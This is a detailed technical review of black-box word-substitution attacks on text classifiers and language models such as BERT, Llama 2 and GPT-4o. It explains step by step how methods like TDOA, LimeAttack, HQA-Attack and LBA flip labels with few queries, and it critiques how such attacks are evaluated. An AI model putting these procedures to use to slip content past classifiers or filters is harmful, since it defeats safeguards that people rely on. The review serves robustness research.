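### Victim models whose labels vary

SEP-Attack needs surrogates with the same labels as the victim model. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, consider victims for which this is difficult. Some classifiers give a text several labels at once, such as "joy", "surprise" and "love". A language model may answer "happy" even if that label isn't on the list it received. Their attack, TDOA, replaces these labels with a few broad groups:

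1. Send the victim model 50 texts and record the labels it returns.
2. Turn each text and its labels into a vector, and sort the vectors into three clusters.
3. Train a surrogate to predict which cluster a text belongs to.
4. For a new text, find the cluster whose average vector is least similar to the text's own.
5. Replace the words whose deletion most raises the probability of that distant cluster, choosing the synonyms that raise it furthest.
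6. Stop when the surrogate's answer changes or the similarity to the original text falls to 0.94.

In the paper's example, "Mike hate this awful food", the surrogate gives the distant cluster a probability of 0.06. Deleting "hate" or "awful" raises that probability most, so the attack starts with "hate" and replaces it with "abhor".

The table gives TDOA's success rates with one and five finished texts. Emotion is a set of Twitter messages with six labels, and SST5 contains film-review sentences with five labels, from very negative to very positive.

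| Victim model | Emotion, 1 query | Emotion, 5 queries | SST5, 1 query | SST5, 5 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.8% | 63.7% | 32.0% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 75.2% | 50.8% | 80.7% |

The best query-based attack in the comparison succeeded on 56% to 67% of texts with 12 to 17 queries. TDOA's query counts leave out the 50 queries used to train the surrogate, but these add only half a query per text if the attacker alters 100 texts.

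For a language model, Wang and colleagues define success as any change of label, so shifts from "very negative" to "negative" and from "joy" to "happy" both count. Such changes are easier to achieve than turning a positive review into a negative one. For classifiers with several labels, they measure the average share of the original labels that disappear. Against a BERT classifier on Emotion, this share was 42.3% with one query.

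It is also doubtful that the surrogate works as intended. It has 12 layers but trains on only 50 texts, in batches of 32 for three passes, which gives six updates. Unless it started from pre-trained weights, it can't have learned much. Yet it did better than well-informed surrogates. Results fell by 26 percentage points when Wang and colleagues replaced it with a model trained on the same data as the victim, and by 23 points when they replaced it with Claude for the language models.

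The clusters don't seem to depend much on meaning either, since vectors that record only which words occur worked about as well as those from a modern sentence encoder. Aiming at the most distant cluster raised average success against the language models from 37.1% to 45.5%. Using four clusters instead of three also raised success, but lowered the similarity to the original texts. These results fit a simpler explanation, that the attack works mainly by making larger changes in meaning. Comparing the attack with random synonym replacement at the same similarity could test this.

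### Using failed transfers as a starting point

An altered text that fails to fool the victim model may still be closer to its decision boundary than the original. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine transfer with a direct attack. They first alter the text with a particle-swarm search on a local recurrent network, using HowNet substitutes, and send the result to BERT, the victim model. If BERT still gives the correct label, they continue from the altered text and query BERT to find better replacements, starting at the positions the local search changed. After every 200 texts, they retrain the local network on BERT's outputs, which takes no extra queries.

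The table shows how the average number of queries per success fell as each part was added. The local network was not retrained on SNLI because of the computing time.

| Method | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack on BERT | 838 | 181 | 101 |
| Transfer first, then restart from the original text | 745 | 136 | 60 |
| Continue from the failed text | 592 | 120 | 47 |
| Try the recorded positions first | 489 | 99 | 43 |
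| Retrain the local network | 418 | 81 | – |

On IMDB, successful transfers account for only about 22% of the total reduction in queries. Most of the reduction comes from information in the failed transfers, so a surrogate can be useful even when nearly nine in ten of its texts fail. On SNLI, where transfer worked more often, successful transfers account for about 70%. Retraining improved transfer only slightly, from 10.6% to 13.4% on IMDB, but still reduced the number of queries.

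The complete method succeeded about as often as the direct attack on IMDB and slightly more often on the other two datasets. The averages in the table seem to exclude failed attacks. Over all texts, the method averaged 438 queries on IMDB, 154 on SST-2 and 142 on SNLI, still at most about half as many as the direct attack.

However, the particle-swarm baseline uses many queries. On SST-2, Zhang and colleagues report that TextFooler used 58 queries, fewer than the 81 their own method used, but it succeeded on 77.9% of texts, compared with 92.3%, and changed more than twice as many words. On SNLI, TextFooler used 60 queries to their method's 43 but succeeded on 94.1% of texts, compared with 84.0%. On IMDB, they compare their 418 queries with the 1,134 that Jin and colleagues reported in 2019, a 63% reduction. Compared with the 706 queries in the 2022 rerun, the reduction is 41%.

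## Attacks that see only the predicted label

A transfer attack doesn't need the victim model's scores because it searches on surrogate models. Searching on the victim model itself is harder in the hard-label setting, because a small edit rarely changes the label and the attacker can't see any other effect.

Deletion ranking stops working when the attacker sees only the predicted label, because nearly every word gets a score of zero. An attacker could delete each word of a 200-word review in turn, get "negative" 200 times, and still not know which word to change first. A query with two possible answers provides one bit of information if both are equally likely, and less otherwise. If one deletion in a hundred changes the label, each query provides 0.08 bits on average.

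Labels are more informative near the decision boundary. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) builds on an earlier finding that swapping a few words in a text that already fools a model often restores the correct label. Most hard-label attacks therefore start with a heavily altered text on the wrong side of the boundary and work back towards the original.

### A random start and a way back

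Saxena (2020), in *TextDecepter*, described one of the first attacks on text that need only labels. It looks for the most important sentence and then for the most important word in it. Later attacks mostly copied a different approach, from Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*:

1. Replace randomly chosen words with random synonyms, one at a time, and query after each change. Stop when the label changes or 30% of the words are different.
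2. Put each original word back on its own and note which ones leave the label wrong. Then restore those words together, starting with the one that makes the text most similar to the original, and stop before the correct label returns.
3. Improve the text further with a genetic algorithm.

For example, the random start might turn the negative review "A dull plot, stale jokes and a wooden lead sink this film" into "A muted plot, antiquated jokes and a timber lead submerge this film", which the victim model labels positive. Restoring "dull" makes the label negative again, so "muted" has to stay. Restoring only "stale", "wooden" or "sink" leaves the label positive. The attack restores "sink" and then "wooden", but restoring "stale" as well makes the label negative. The final text therefore keeps only "muted" and "antiquated", after at most seven queries.

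The genetic algorithm has a different objective from the one by Alzantot and colleagues. Because it has no access to probabilities, it maximises similarity to the original text, which the attacker can compute locally, and queries the victim model only to check that the label is still wrong. To mutate a text, it puts the original word back in place of a changed one. If that restores the correct label, it tests all the synonyms, up to 50, and keeps the one that gives the most similar text. One mutation can therefore take 51 queries, and a generation of 30 texts can take about 1,500.

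With BERT as the victim model, the random start changed 20.1% of the words in IMDB reviews. Restoring original words lowered this to 6.0%, and the genetic algorithm then lowered it to 3.1%. The complete attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 1.1%, compared with 13.6% for TextFooler, which changed 6.1% of the words. An attacker with plenty of queries can evidently be very effective without seeing the model's scores. Later research has mostly tried to get similar results with fewer queries.

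### Learning importance from label changes

TextHacker estimates importance while it works back from the random start. It keeps a table with a weight for every candidate word at every position, all initially zero. In each step it alters up to five of the changed words, either restoring the original or trying another candidate, and sends the result to the victim model. The weights then change as follows:

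- If the label is still wrong, the new word gains 0.5 and the word it replaced loses 1.
- If the correct label returns, the new word loses 0.5 and the word it replaced gains 1.

A position's importance is the sum of its weights. Suppose the attack replaces "antiquated" with "old" and the label stays wrong. The position's importance falls by 0.5, because the wrong label didn't depend on "antiquated". If the correct label returns, the importance rises by 0.5. The attack is more likely to alter positions with low importance, so it tends to leave the decisive words alone and restore the others. WordBlitz later adopted a similar scheme and added starting weights from a surrogate model.

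With 2,000 queries per text, TextHacker succeeded on 81.5% of IMDB reviews against BERT and changed 3.4% of the words. Without its learned word-importance weights, it succeeded on 79.6% and changed 6.2%. The weights therefore hardly affect the success rate, but they nearly halve the share of words changed.

### How LimeAttack ranks words from labels

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *LimeAttack*, avoid the random start. Their attack begins with the original text, ranks its words and replaces them in order, as a soft-label attack would. To get a ranking from labels, it masks several words at once, which changes the label more often than masking one. It then fits a linear surrogate model that predicts the label from the words that remain:

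g(X, θ) = θ_0 + Σ θ_i · 1[x_i in X]

The term 1[x_i in X] is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is masked, and the fitted number θ_i is the word's importance. This is the explanation method LIME. The fit minimises

Σ π(X′) · (label of X′ − g(X′, θ))² + Ω(θ)

over the masked copies X′. Here π gives each copy a weight based on its similarity to the original, and Ω penalises the number of words with a nonzero importance. With the published settings, all the weights π lie between 0.998 and 1, so they have almost no effect.

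In the three-word review "Awful, dreadful film", either adjective is enough for the victim model to predict "negative", and "film" has no effect. Masking only one adjective therefore leaves the label unchanged, which is why masking several words helps.

| "Awful" | "Dreadful" | Label, with or without "film" |
|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | negative (1) |
| masked | kept | negative (1) |
| kept | masked | negative (1) |
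| masked | masked | positive (0) |

Deleting any single word leaves the label negative, so all three deletion scores are zero. The linear model uses all eight combinations of kept and masked words. The average label is 1 when "awful" is present and 0.5 when it is masked, so its importance is 0.5. "Dreadful" also gets 0.5, and "film" gets 0. This calculation leaves out the penalty and weights all copies equally.

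LimeAttack can't test every combination in a longer text. It makes as many randomly masked copies as the text has words, so a 20-word sentence takes 20 queries. The model then has to estimate 21 numbers from 20 labels, many of which may be the same, so the ranking is rough. The Yahoo questions in the tests average 151 words, so one copy per word would exceed the budget of 100 queries.

The replacement stage also has no scores to show which partly altered text is closest to changing the label. The attack carries about ten texts forward at a time, choosing a third for high similarity to the original, a third for low similarity and a third at random. Keeping only the most similar texts lowered the success rate on MR from 39.3% to 35.8%.

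Zhu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it changed less than 10% of the words. With 100 queries against BERT on MR, LimeAttack succeeded on 29.2% of texts, while four attacks with random starts succeeded on 26.5% to 27.0%. LimeAttack's word ranking is still useful, since with 1,000 queries the success rate was 39.3% with the ranking and 30.1% when the attack replaced words in random order.

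Another of their tests gives an idea of how many more queries an attack needs without scores. With no limit on queries, LimeAttack succeeded on 47.6% of MR texts against BERT and used 821 queries on average. TextFooler, which sees the scores, succeeded on 46.5% under the same 10% limit and used 51, so LimeAttack needed about 16 times as many queries for nearly the same success rate.

### Estimated gradients and transition words

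Other attacks keep the random start but replace the genetic algorithm. *TextHoaxer* (Ye, Miao and colleagues, 2022) treats each substitution as a move from one word vector to another. Its objective combines the new text's similarity to the original, each new word's similarity to the word it replaces, and a penalty on the number of changed words. The attack estimates this objective's gradient from random trial changes, moves the vectors accordingly, and uses them to choose real words. *LeapAttack*, also by Ye and colleagues, first moves the text close to the decision boundary and estimates the gradient there, converting between words and vectors throughout.

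Estimating a gradient takes queries, and a direction computed for vectors may not lead to a suitable word. *SSPAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues) therefore swaps words directly. It first restores as many original words as possible. For a word that is still changed, it samples five synonyms and looks for one that keeps the label wrong, called the anchor. It then considers only synonyms close to the anchor and tests them in order of similarity to the original word, stopping at the first that keeps the label wrong. For "dull", the anchor might be "muted", and the attack might then test "flat" and "lacklustre" but not "blunt", which is too far from "muted".

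*HQA-Attack*, from many of the same researchers, refines both steps. After restoring each word, it recalculates which to restore next, because each restoration changes the other words' similarity scores. For eight changed words, this can take between 8 and 36 queries. It then looks for better synonyms for the words that must stay changed. It picks a transition word from five random synonyms, much like SSPAttack's anchor, and compares it with five of the transition word's own synonyms. If one of these raises the text's similarity to the original by 0.03 and another lowers it by 0.01, they get weights of 0.75 and −0.25. The weighted average points towards the first word and away from the second. The attacker computes the similarities locally, so estimating this direction takes no queries. The attack queries the classifier only to check the words the direction leads to.

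Restoring original words matters more on long texts. When HQA-Attack was allowed up to 1,000 queries against a convolutional network, its random start changed 31.0% of the words in IMDB reviews, and the full attack reduced this to 3.3%. The figure was 3.9% without the search for better synonyms and 17.2% without restoration. On the short texts of MR, the full attack changed 11.2% of the words, and removing either step raised this by less than 1.5 percentage points.

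Against BERT on IMDB, HQA-Attack changed 3.6% of the words with 1,000 queries, compared with 5.0% for LeapAttack and 5.2% for TextHoaxer. *SSPAttack* reports 2.5% for its own method, but the two papers evidently tested under different conditions, since the hard-label genetic attack changed 3.4% of the words in *SSPAttack* and 5.6% in the HQA-Attack paper.

### How LBA samples texts

Guo and colleagues designed LBA for budgets as low as 50 queries. They criticise earlier attacks for settling one position before moving to the next, which can rule out good combinations. LBA can return to any position that the random start changed. It chooses its moves in the style of Metropolis-Hastings, a method for sampling from a distribution too complicated to sample directly. Metropolis-Hastings proposes a random change to the current sample, compares the two versions' probabilities, and usually moves to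 the more probable one. It occasionally accepts a less probable version, which helps it avoid getting stuck.

LBA works as follows:

1. Create a text that fools the victim model with the usual random start, and restore some of the original words.
2. Pick one of the changed positions at random and propose a random synonym for it.
3. Calculate an acceptance rate for the proposed text, without querying the victim model.
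4. Draw a random number between 0 and a fixed setting β. If the acceptance rate is lower, discard the proposal and return to step 2. Otherwise, make the proposed text the current one and query the victim model.
5. If the label is wrong, update the record of useful positions and try to restore more original words. Continue from step 2 until the budget runs out.

The acceptance rate compares the proposed text x′ with the current text x*:

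α = min(1, [π(x′) · g(x* | x′)] / [π(x*) · g(x′ | x*)])

The target function π is the product of two scores, A and Q. The first comes from the record of positions. For each position, LBA counts how often it was among the changes in a text that got the wrong label, and a softmax turns these counts into the scores A. The second, Q, measures the quality of the text:

Q = 0.25 × similarity + 0.50 × reduction in changed words + 0.15 × grammar + 0.10 × perplexity

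Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so fluent texts usually have low perplexity. The attacker makes the measurements on their own computer, using a sentence encoder, a grammar checker and the small language model GPT-2.

In an invented example, three changed positions have counts of 2, 1 and 0, so their A scores are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The last accepted change was at the second position, and the current text has a quality of 0.60, so its π is 0.24 × 0.60, or about 0.15. One proposal changes the first position and has a quality of 0.55, so its π is about 0.37. Another changes the third position and has a quality of 0.65, so its π is about 0.06. If we ignore the factor g and set β = 1, LBA always accepts the first proposal and accepts the second about 40% of the time. Rejecting a proposal takes some computing time but uses no query. The Blockwise Bayesian Attack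 also picks promising texts before querying, but it learns from the classifier's scores.

Some of LBA's published formulas seem to work against the attack's aim. The perplexity term raises the quality score as a text becomes less fluent. The factor g, which Guo and colleagues base on similarity, slightly lowers the acceptance rate of texts that are closer to the original. Both effects are small. The paper also cites the convergence guarantee of Metropolis-Hastings sampling, which applies to long runs with a fixed target. LBA's target changes as the counts grow, and a run may last only a few dozen queries.

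### Results with small budgets

All the hard-label attacks in the comparison use the same random start, which determines whether they succeed, so their success rates are identical. They differ only in how much of the text they leave changed. The table shows the percentage of words changed in attacks on BERT with the smallest query budgets, which include the queries for the random start.

| Test set | Budget | Success rate | LBA | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack | Hard-label genetic |
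|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 90.7% | 14.0% | 21.6% | 23.6% | 25.2% | 31.0% |
| AG News | 100 | 78.0% | 14.3% | 25.4% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 39.3% |
| Yelp | 200 | 97.1% | 8.2% | 17.2% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 34.2% |
| IMDB | 400 | 87.3% | 4.2% | 14.1% | 19.9% | 17.9% | 22.9% |

In a 215-word IMDB review, LBA would change about 9 words and TextHoaxer about 30. LBA's advantage is smaller on short texts when the attacker has more queries. On MR with 150 queries, LBA changed 12.1% of the words and HQA-Attack 14.4%.

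LBA's lead on long texts may depend partly on how well the other attacks ran. In Guo and colleagues' tests on IMDB with 1,000 queries, HQA-Attack changed 10.1% of words and LBA changed 3.7%. *HQA-Attack* reports 3.6% against BERT with the same budget, which would remove LBA's lead. The two papers may have used different copies of BERT or counted the queries for the random start differently.

An ablation on MR tested the two parts of the target function separately. The attack changed 16.6% of the words with only the quality score, 19.6% with only the record of positions, and 14.0% with both. Guo and colleagues describe this as a test with 100 queries, but the figures for the full attack match their results with 50. The record made queries more productive, raising the share of accepted texts that fooled BERT from 21.8% to 28.8%. But with only the quality score, the attack already changed fewer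 words than TextHoaxer (21.6%), so much of LBA's advantage seems to come from filtering out poor texts before querying.

LBA also had the best similarity, grammar and perplexity of the hard-label attacks in these tests, partly because its quality score uses the same kinds of measurements as the evaluation.

### Tests on language models

Guo and colleagues also attacked three language models, using the smallest budgets, 50 queries on MR and 200 on Yelp. The last column of the table gives the lowest figure among TextHoaxer, LeapAttack and HQA-Attack.

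| Victim model and test set | Success rate | Words changed by LBA | Words changed by next-best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, MR | 89.6% | 14.9% | 21.0% |
| Llama 2, Yelp | 63.1% | 12.9% | 27.9% |
| Vicuna, MR | 96.6% | 11.4% | 14.8% |
| Vicuna, Yelp | 74.7% | 9.8% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o, MR | 71.7% | 19.8% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o, Yelp | 50.7% | 22.3% | 31.4% |

GPT-4o was the hardest to fool, and LBA had to change about 34 words in an average Yelp review to fool it. The exact model is uncertain, because the paper gives its version as "GPT-4o-mini-tts", which is a text-to-speech system. All three are far weaker than current language models.

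Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* that hard-label attacks in general work by swapping words in the input to a single model, while many deployed systems combine several components.

### Why attacks with less information succeed more often

With 50 queries on MR, the hard-label attacks fooled BERT on 90.7% of texts, while TextFooler, which had access to BERT's scores, fooled it on 13.7%. This seems to suggest that scores are of little use.

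The main reason is that TextFooler uses its first queries to rank the words, so it may have changed only a word or two when its budget runs out. The random start changes another word with each query, so 20 queries can alter most of a sentence. These large edits quickly produce a wrong label, which the comparison counts as a success however many words the attack has changed.

Limiting the number of changed words removes most of this advantage. With 100 queries against BERT on MR, LeapAttack succeeded on 93.6% of texts when it could change any number of words. It succeeded on 63.1% in the tests in *SEP-Attack*, which allowed changes to at most 15% of the words, and on 26.5% when Zhu and colleagues required changes to less than 10%. The three tests differ in other ways, but the limit probably explains most of the fall. TextFooler, which sees the model's scores, succeeded on 46.5% under the 10%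 limit with an average of 51 queries. This suggests that scores help a great deal when edits have to be small.

With 150 queries on MR, LBA succeeded on 94.6% of texts and changed 12.1% of the words, while TextFooler succeeded on 73.2% and changed 14.9%, so larger edits don't explain LBA's higher success rate here. However, TextFooler has a strict similarity filter, while LBA counts similarity as only one part of a score and can accept a poor synonym if the other parts are good enough.

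### Whether readers still see the original label

To check whether the altered texts kept their meaning, Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify those that fooled BERT with the smallest budgets.

| Test set | GPT-4o accuracy on original texts | Original label recovered, LBA | Original label recovered, TextHoaxer | LBA texts rated "fully understood" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 91.5% | 66.2% | 66.1% | 38.0% |
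| AG News | 89.4% | 87.4% | 82.1% | 15.5% |
| Yelp | 98.4% | 94.7% | 93.0% | 32.4% |
| IMDB | 93.3% | 91.9% | 88.8% | 68.0% |

On the three sets with longer texts, GPT-4o usually recovered the original label. On MR, it failed to do so for about a third of LBA's texts, compared with 8.5% of the original texts. LBA did no better than TextHoaxer on MR, although it changed far fewer words. LBA's success rate on MR was 90.7%, but if GPT-4o's answers are right, the classifier made genuine errors on only about 60% of texts (0.907 × 0.662).

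GPT-4o is an imperfect judge because word-swap attacks have fooled it too, but human readers gave similar results. Ten volunteers classified 50 texts from each dataset after the attacks had altered them, using 100 queries on MR and 700 on IMDB. The volunteers chose the original label for 70.4% of LBA's MR texts and 90.6% of its IMDB texts. For the next-best attacks, the figures were 67.5% and 88.6%, and these gaps are too small to show a clear difference with so few texts.

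Hard-label attacks did better in other human tests. Volunteers in the HQA-Attack paper correctly labelled 87.4% of the attack's MR texts, compared with 65.2% in the test by Guo and colleagues. The paper's main experiments allowed 1,000 queries, so the attack probably restored more of the original words. Zhu and colleagues, who limited changes to less than 10% of the words, found that readers correctly labelled 76.7% of LimeAttack's MR texts, compared with 81.2% of the originals.

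A synonym list can supply unsuitable replacements even when an attack changes few words. In one published example, LBA changed "prompt" service to "expeditious" and "top notch" to "top buttocks" to make Llama 2 misclassify a positive restaurant review.

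## What the reported query counts and success rates measure

Published counts of TextFooler's queries against BERT on MR range from 77 to 166 per text. Jin and colleagues reported the highest count in 2019, and Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) measured the lowest in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. A new method that needed 90 queries would use 46% fewer than the highest count and 17% more than the lowest.

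The papers use different copies of BERT, different samples of texts and sometimes different settings. For example, Jin and colleagues describe a minimum similarity of 0.7 between a word and its replacement, while *BufferSearch* gives 0.5, as do Morris and colleagues. The lower minimum lets in more candidates.

### When a looser search space looks like a better search

Yoo and colleagues built their benchmark to separate the effect of the search algorithm from that of the search space. They ran ten search methods with the same candidates and the same checks on meaning and grammar, then repeated the test in two other search spaces. The victim models were BERT on Yelp, MR and the entailment dataset SNLI, and a recurrent network on Yelp and MR. The team attacked 1,000 texts each from Yelp and SNLI and 500 from MR, with no limit on queries in the main test. Each method could change each word only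 once.

The table shows the lowest and highest success rates among the ten methods against BERT.

| Test set | Strict word-vector candidates | WordNet candidates | HowNet candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 29.9–47.2% | 53.7–74.9% | 72.3–96.6% |
| MR | 17.0–21.8% | 53.4–65.8% | 48.8–82.4% |
| SNLI | 18.3–20.1% | 46.2–52.6% | 68.4–89.4% |

On all three datasets, the worst method with WordNet or HowNet candidates succeeded more often than the best method with word-vector candidates. If a paper introduces a new search method together with looser candidates, readers can't tell which raised the success rate.

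Jin and colleagues reported a success rate of 95.8% for TextFooler on SNLI, compared with 70.0% for the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues, but the two attacks filtered their candidates differently. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches on MR with TextFooler's filters, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of texts and TextFooler's greedy search on 91.1%. With much stricter filters, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%. TextFooler's higher success rate therefore came from its looser filters. The advantage of its search is that it used 77 queries, compared with 3,226 for the genetic search.

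Strict filters also lower the query count, because they leave fewer candidates to test. TextFooler's search needed 27 queries on MR with the stricter filters. On SNLI with word-vector candidates, Yoo and colleagues found that a greedy search with no ranking used 7 queries per success, while deletion ranking used 22 because it took one query for every word, even though few words had any candidates.

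The comparison also depends on text length, because the queries for a ranking-based attack grow in proportion to the number of words, while those for greedy and beam search grow with the square of that number. Yoo and colleagues therefore recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and ranking for longer ones. Particle swarm search was rarely worth the extra queries. It averaged 6.3 times as many as the wide beam search, excluding one extreme case, and succeeded only 1.2% more often.

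### Averages over successful attacks

Yoo and colleagues average queries over only successful attacks. This can make a better attack look worse, as in the following invented example with ten texts and a limit of 400 queries per text.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Six easy texts | succeeds, 50 queries each | succeeds, 50 queries each |
| Two harder texts | fails, 400 queries each | succeeds, 310 queries each |
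| Two hardest texts | fails, 400 queries each | fails, 400 queries each |
| Average over successes | 50 | 115 |
| Average over all texts | 190 | 172 |
| All queries divided by successes | 317 | 215 |

Attack B uses no more queries than attack A on any text and succeeds on two more texts, but its average query count over successes is more than twice as high. In practice, the average over successes can differ greatly from the average over all texts. On SST-2, the transfer-and-search method in *Textual Adversarial Attacking with Limited Queries* averaged 81 queries over successes and 154 over all texts.

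Perturbation rates are also hard to compare when success rates differ. With 400 queries per IMDB review, TextFooler changed 3.1% of the words in the tests by Guo and colleagues, compared with 4.2% for LBA. But TextFooler succeeded on only 40% of the reviews, probably the easiest ones, while LBA succeeded on 87%. With 1,000 queries, TextFooler succeeded on 75% of the reviews and its perturbation rate rose to 5.4%.

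### Queries spent before the attack

Some methods use queries on training a surrogate model or building a dataset prior, and then report only the queries made during the attack. If the preparation takes C queries and the attacker alters N texts at q queries each, the full average is

queries per text = q + C / N

If an attack uses 30 queries per text after 100,000 queries of preparation, its average including preparation is 1,030 queries per text for 100 texts, 130 for 1,000 texts and 40 for 10,000. A rival that uses 120 queries per text and needs no preparation uses fewer queries in total for fewer than about 1,100 texts. The reported figure of 25 queries for ABP on MR also excludes preparation. If an attacker builds the prior on the victim model, ABP needs about 10,300 texts before its total query count falls to that of PWWS.

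The query counts in BufferSearch's main results leave out no preparation, but those in its tests with tables filled in advance omit the queries used to fill them. At about 500 queries per review, filling a table from 10,000 IMDB reviews would take about 5 million queries.

### Averages and fixed budgets

Two attacks with similar average query counts can perform very differently under a fixed budget. For example, attack A might need 90 queries to succeed on every text, while attack B needs 20 on four texts out of five and 400 on the fifth. The averages are 90 for A and 96 for B. With a budget of 50 queries, A never succeeds and B succeeds on 80% of texts. With a budget of 100, A succeeds on every text, while B's success rate is still 80%.

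TextFooler averages 255 queries on AG News, but in tests by Guo and colleagues it succeeded on only 36% of texts when limited to 200 queries and 56% when limited to 300. On Yelp, where it averages 406 queries, it succeeded on 63% of texts when limited to 400.

Differences between methods can also shrink or grow with the query budget. *BufferSearch* reports several times as many successes as TextFooler and PWWS at the smallest budgets, but the three attacks' success counts converge as the budget increases. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021) found that TextFooler and a random attack stopped improving at large budgets, whereas genetic search kept finding more adversarial examples, especially on IMDB. Because TextFooler's search is greedy, it can't use extra queries once it has tried every word.

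### Which texts count towards the success rate

Papers use different denominators for success rates. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 texts correctly, and an attack fools it on 60 of those 80. The usual success rate, which covers only the correctly classified texts, is 75%. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides by the whole test set, which gives 60%. Jin and colleagues, in their comparison with earlier attacks, divide the number of wrong predictions by the number of adversarial examples. If both counts include the 20 texts that the classifier got wrong without any attack, the rate is 80%.

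### Random replacement as a baseline

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, questioned whether an attack needs a clever search to do well on the usual tests. They had adapted an image-classifier attack that estimates gradients from queries, and it did little better than existing text attacks. They then tried much simpler rules. One goes through the words in random order, replaces each with a random candidate, and keeps the change if it lowers the victim model's confidence in the correct label. Another always picks the candidate farthest from the original word in the vector space. A third repeats the random replacements until the label changes or it reaches a limit.

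The table gives their results for BERT on MR. "Strict" means the word-vector search space of Yoo and colleagues, and "loose" means any of a word's 50 nearest neighbours, with no checks on meaning or grammar.

| Method | Strict: success (queries) | Loose: success (queries) | Loose: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, one pass | 11.5% (5) | 68.3% (12) | 50.6% |
| Farthest candidate | 12.3% (5) | 78.3% (11) | 27.1% |
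| Random, repeated | 17.3% (15) | 98.7% (16) | 37.5% |
| Deletion ranking | 17.0% (30) | 99.8% (148) | 16.4% |
| Greedy, no ranking | 20.6% (35) | 100.0% (1,112) | 9.2% |
| Particle swarm | 22.0% (2,456) | 100.0% (4,010) | 10.5% |

In the strict space, repeated random replacement did as well as deletion ranking while using half the queries. Berger and colleagues attribute this to the small number of candidates. At a similarity of 0.9 or more, words have 0.72 neighbours on average, or 2.63 if words with no neighbours are excluded. With so few options, testing them all has little advantage over picking one at random. They conclude that the checks are too strict, and the victim models too easy to fool, for these tests to distinguish good searches from bad ones.

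The results in the loose space are weaker evidence against search, because repeated random replacement saved queries by changing more than a third of the words, about four times as many as the greedy search changed.

Berger and colleagues tested only MR and SNLI, which both have short texts. *BufferSearch* tested their repeated random replacement attack on the long reviews in IMDB. It succeeded on about 31% of them, compared with 87% for BufferSearch, but it used a quarter as many queries, so the test doesn't show which is better with equal budgets. The finding that random attacks stop improving on IMDB even with large budgets is better evidence that long texts need a real search.

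### Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

Morris and colleagues asked readers whether the changes preserved the meaning of a text, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both well below 4, the rating for "agree". One of TextFooler's edits turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Half of TextFooler's texts also contained more grammatical errors than their originals, according to a grammar checker.

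They then raised TextFooler's thresholds until readers agreed, on average, that the meaning was preserved. The new minimum similarity was 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and the attack rejected any replacement that introduced an error the grammar checker could detect. The table gives the results for BERT.

| Test set | Meaning rating, before → after | Success rate, before → after | Success without the word-similarity rule |
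|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% | 74.6% |
| MR | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% | 52.9% |

The rule on word similarity accounts for most of the fall. Dropping the grammar check instead raised success by only about one percentage point.

The strict filters probably also reject many good replacements, so the low rates may underestimate how vulnerable BERT is. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people wrote a substantial number of adversarial texts using replacements that preserved the meaning. These texts were no more natural than those of the best algorithms, but people needed far less computation to find them.

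### Why synonym lists supply wrong words

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 replacements that PWWS made in AG News items. Only 20.2% were synonyms of the original word as used in its sentence, while 75.4% matched a different sense of the word. For "recommend", for example, WordNet lists "commend", which fits "I highly recommend it", and "urge", which matches a different sense.

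Word vectors did worse by the same standard. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours, an average of 0.22 were synonyms for the right sense of the word and 1.01 for a wrong sense. About 27 were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the word. These figures may undercount acceptable replacements, because a program assigned the word senses and WordNet doesn't list every acceptable replacement.

Human ratings support the same conclusion, however. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), PWWS and TextFooler got similar ratings when people compared the words alone, but PWWS's ratings fell when people also saw the surrounding text. Attacks that take their candidates from a language model have a different weakness, because a candidate can fit the sentence but change its meaning, as "terrible" does in place of "great".

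### Larger tests with human readers

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 original and altered reviews of up to 50 words. The altered texts came from nine attacks on DistilBERT. Participants correctly labelled 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts. They suspected a computer of changing 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals.

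Participants correctly labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's texts, which was not significantly below the rate for the originals. They correctly labelled 74.8% of PWWS's texts and 63.5% of the particle swarm's. For BAE and CLARE, two attacks that take candidates from a language model, the figure was 55.4%, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. Keeping the label is easier than keeping the meaning, and even TextFooler's texts averaged only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving meaning.

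Changing more words made a text more suspicious and less clear, but had no measurable effect on whether participants chose the right label. One well-placed wrong word can also reverse the meaning of a short review, so a low perturbation rate is weak evidence that an altered text is valid.

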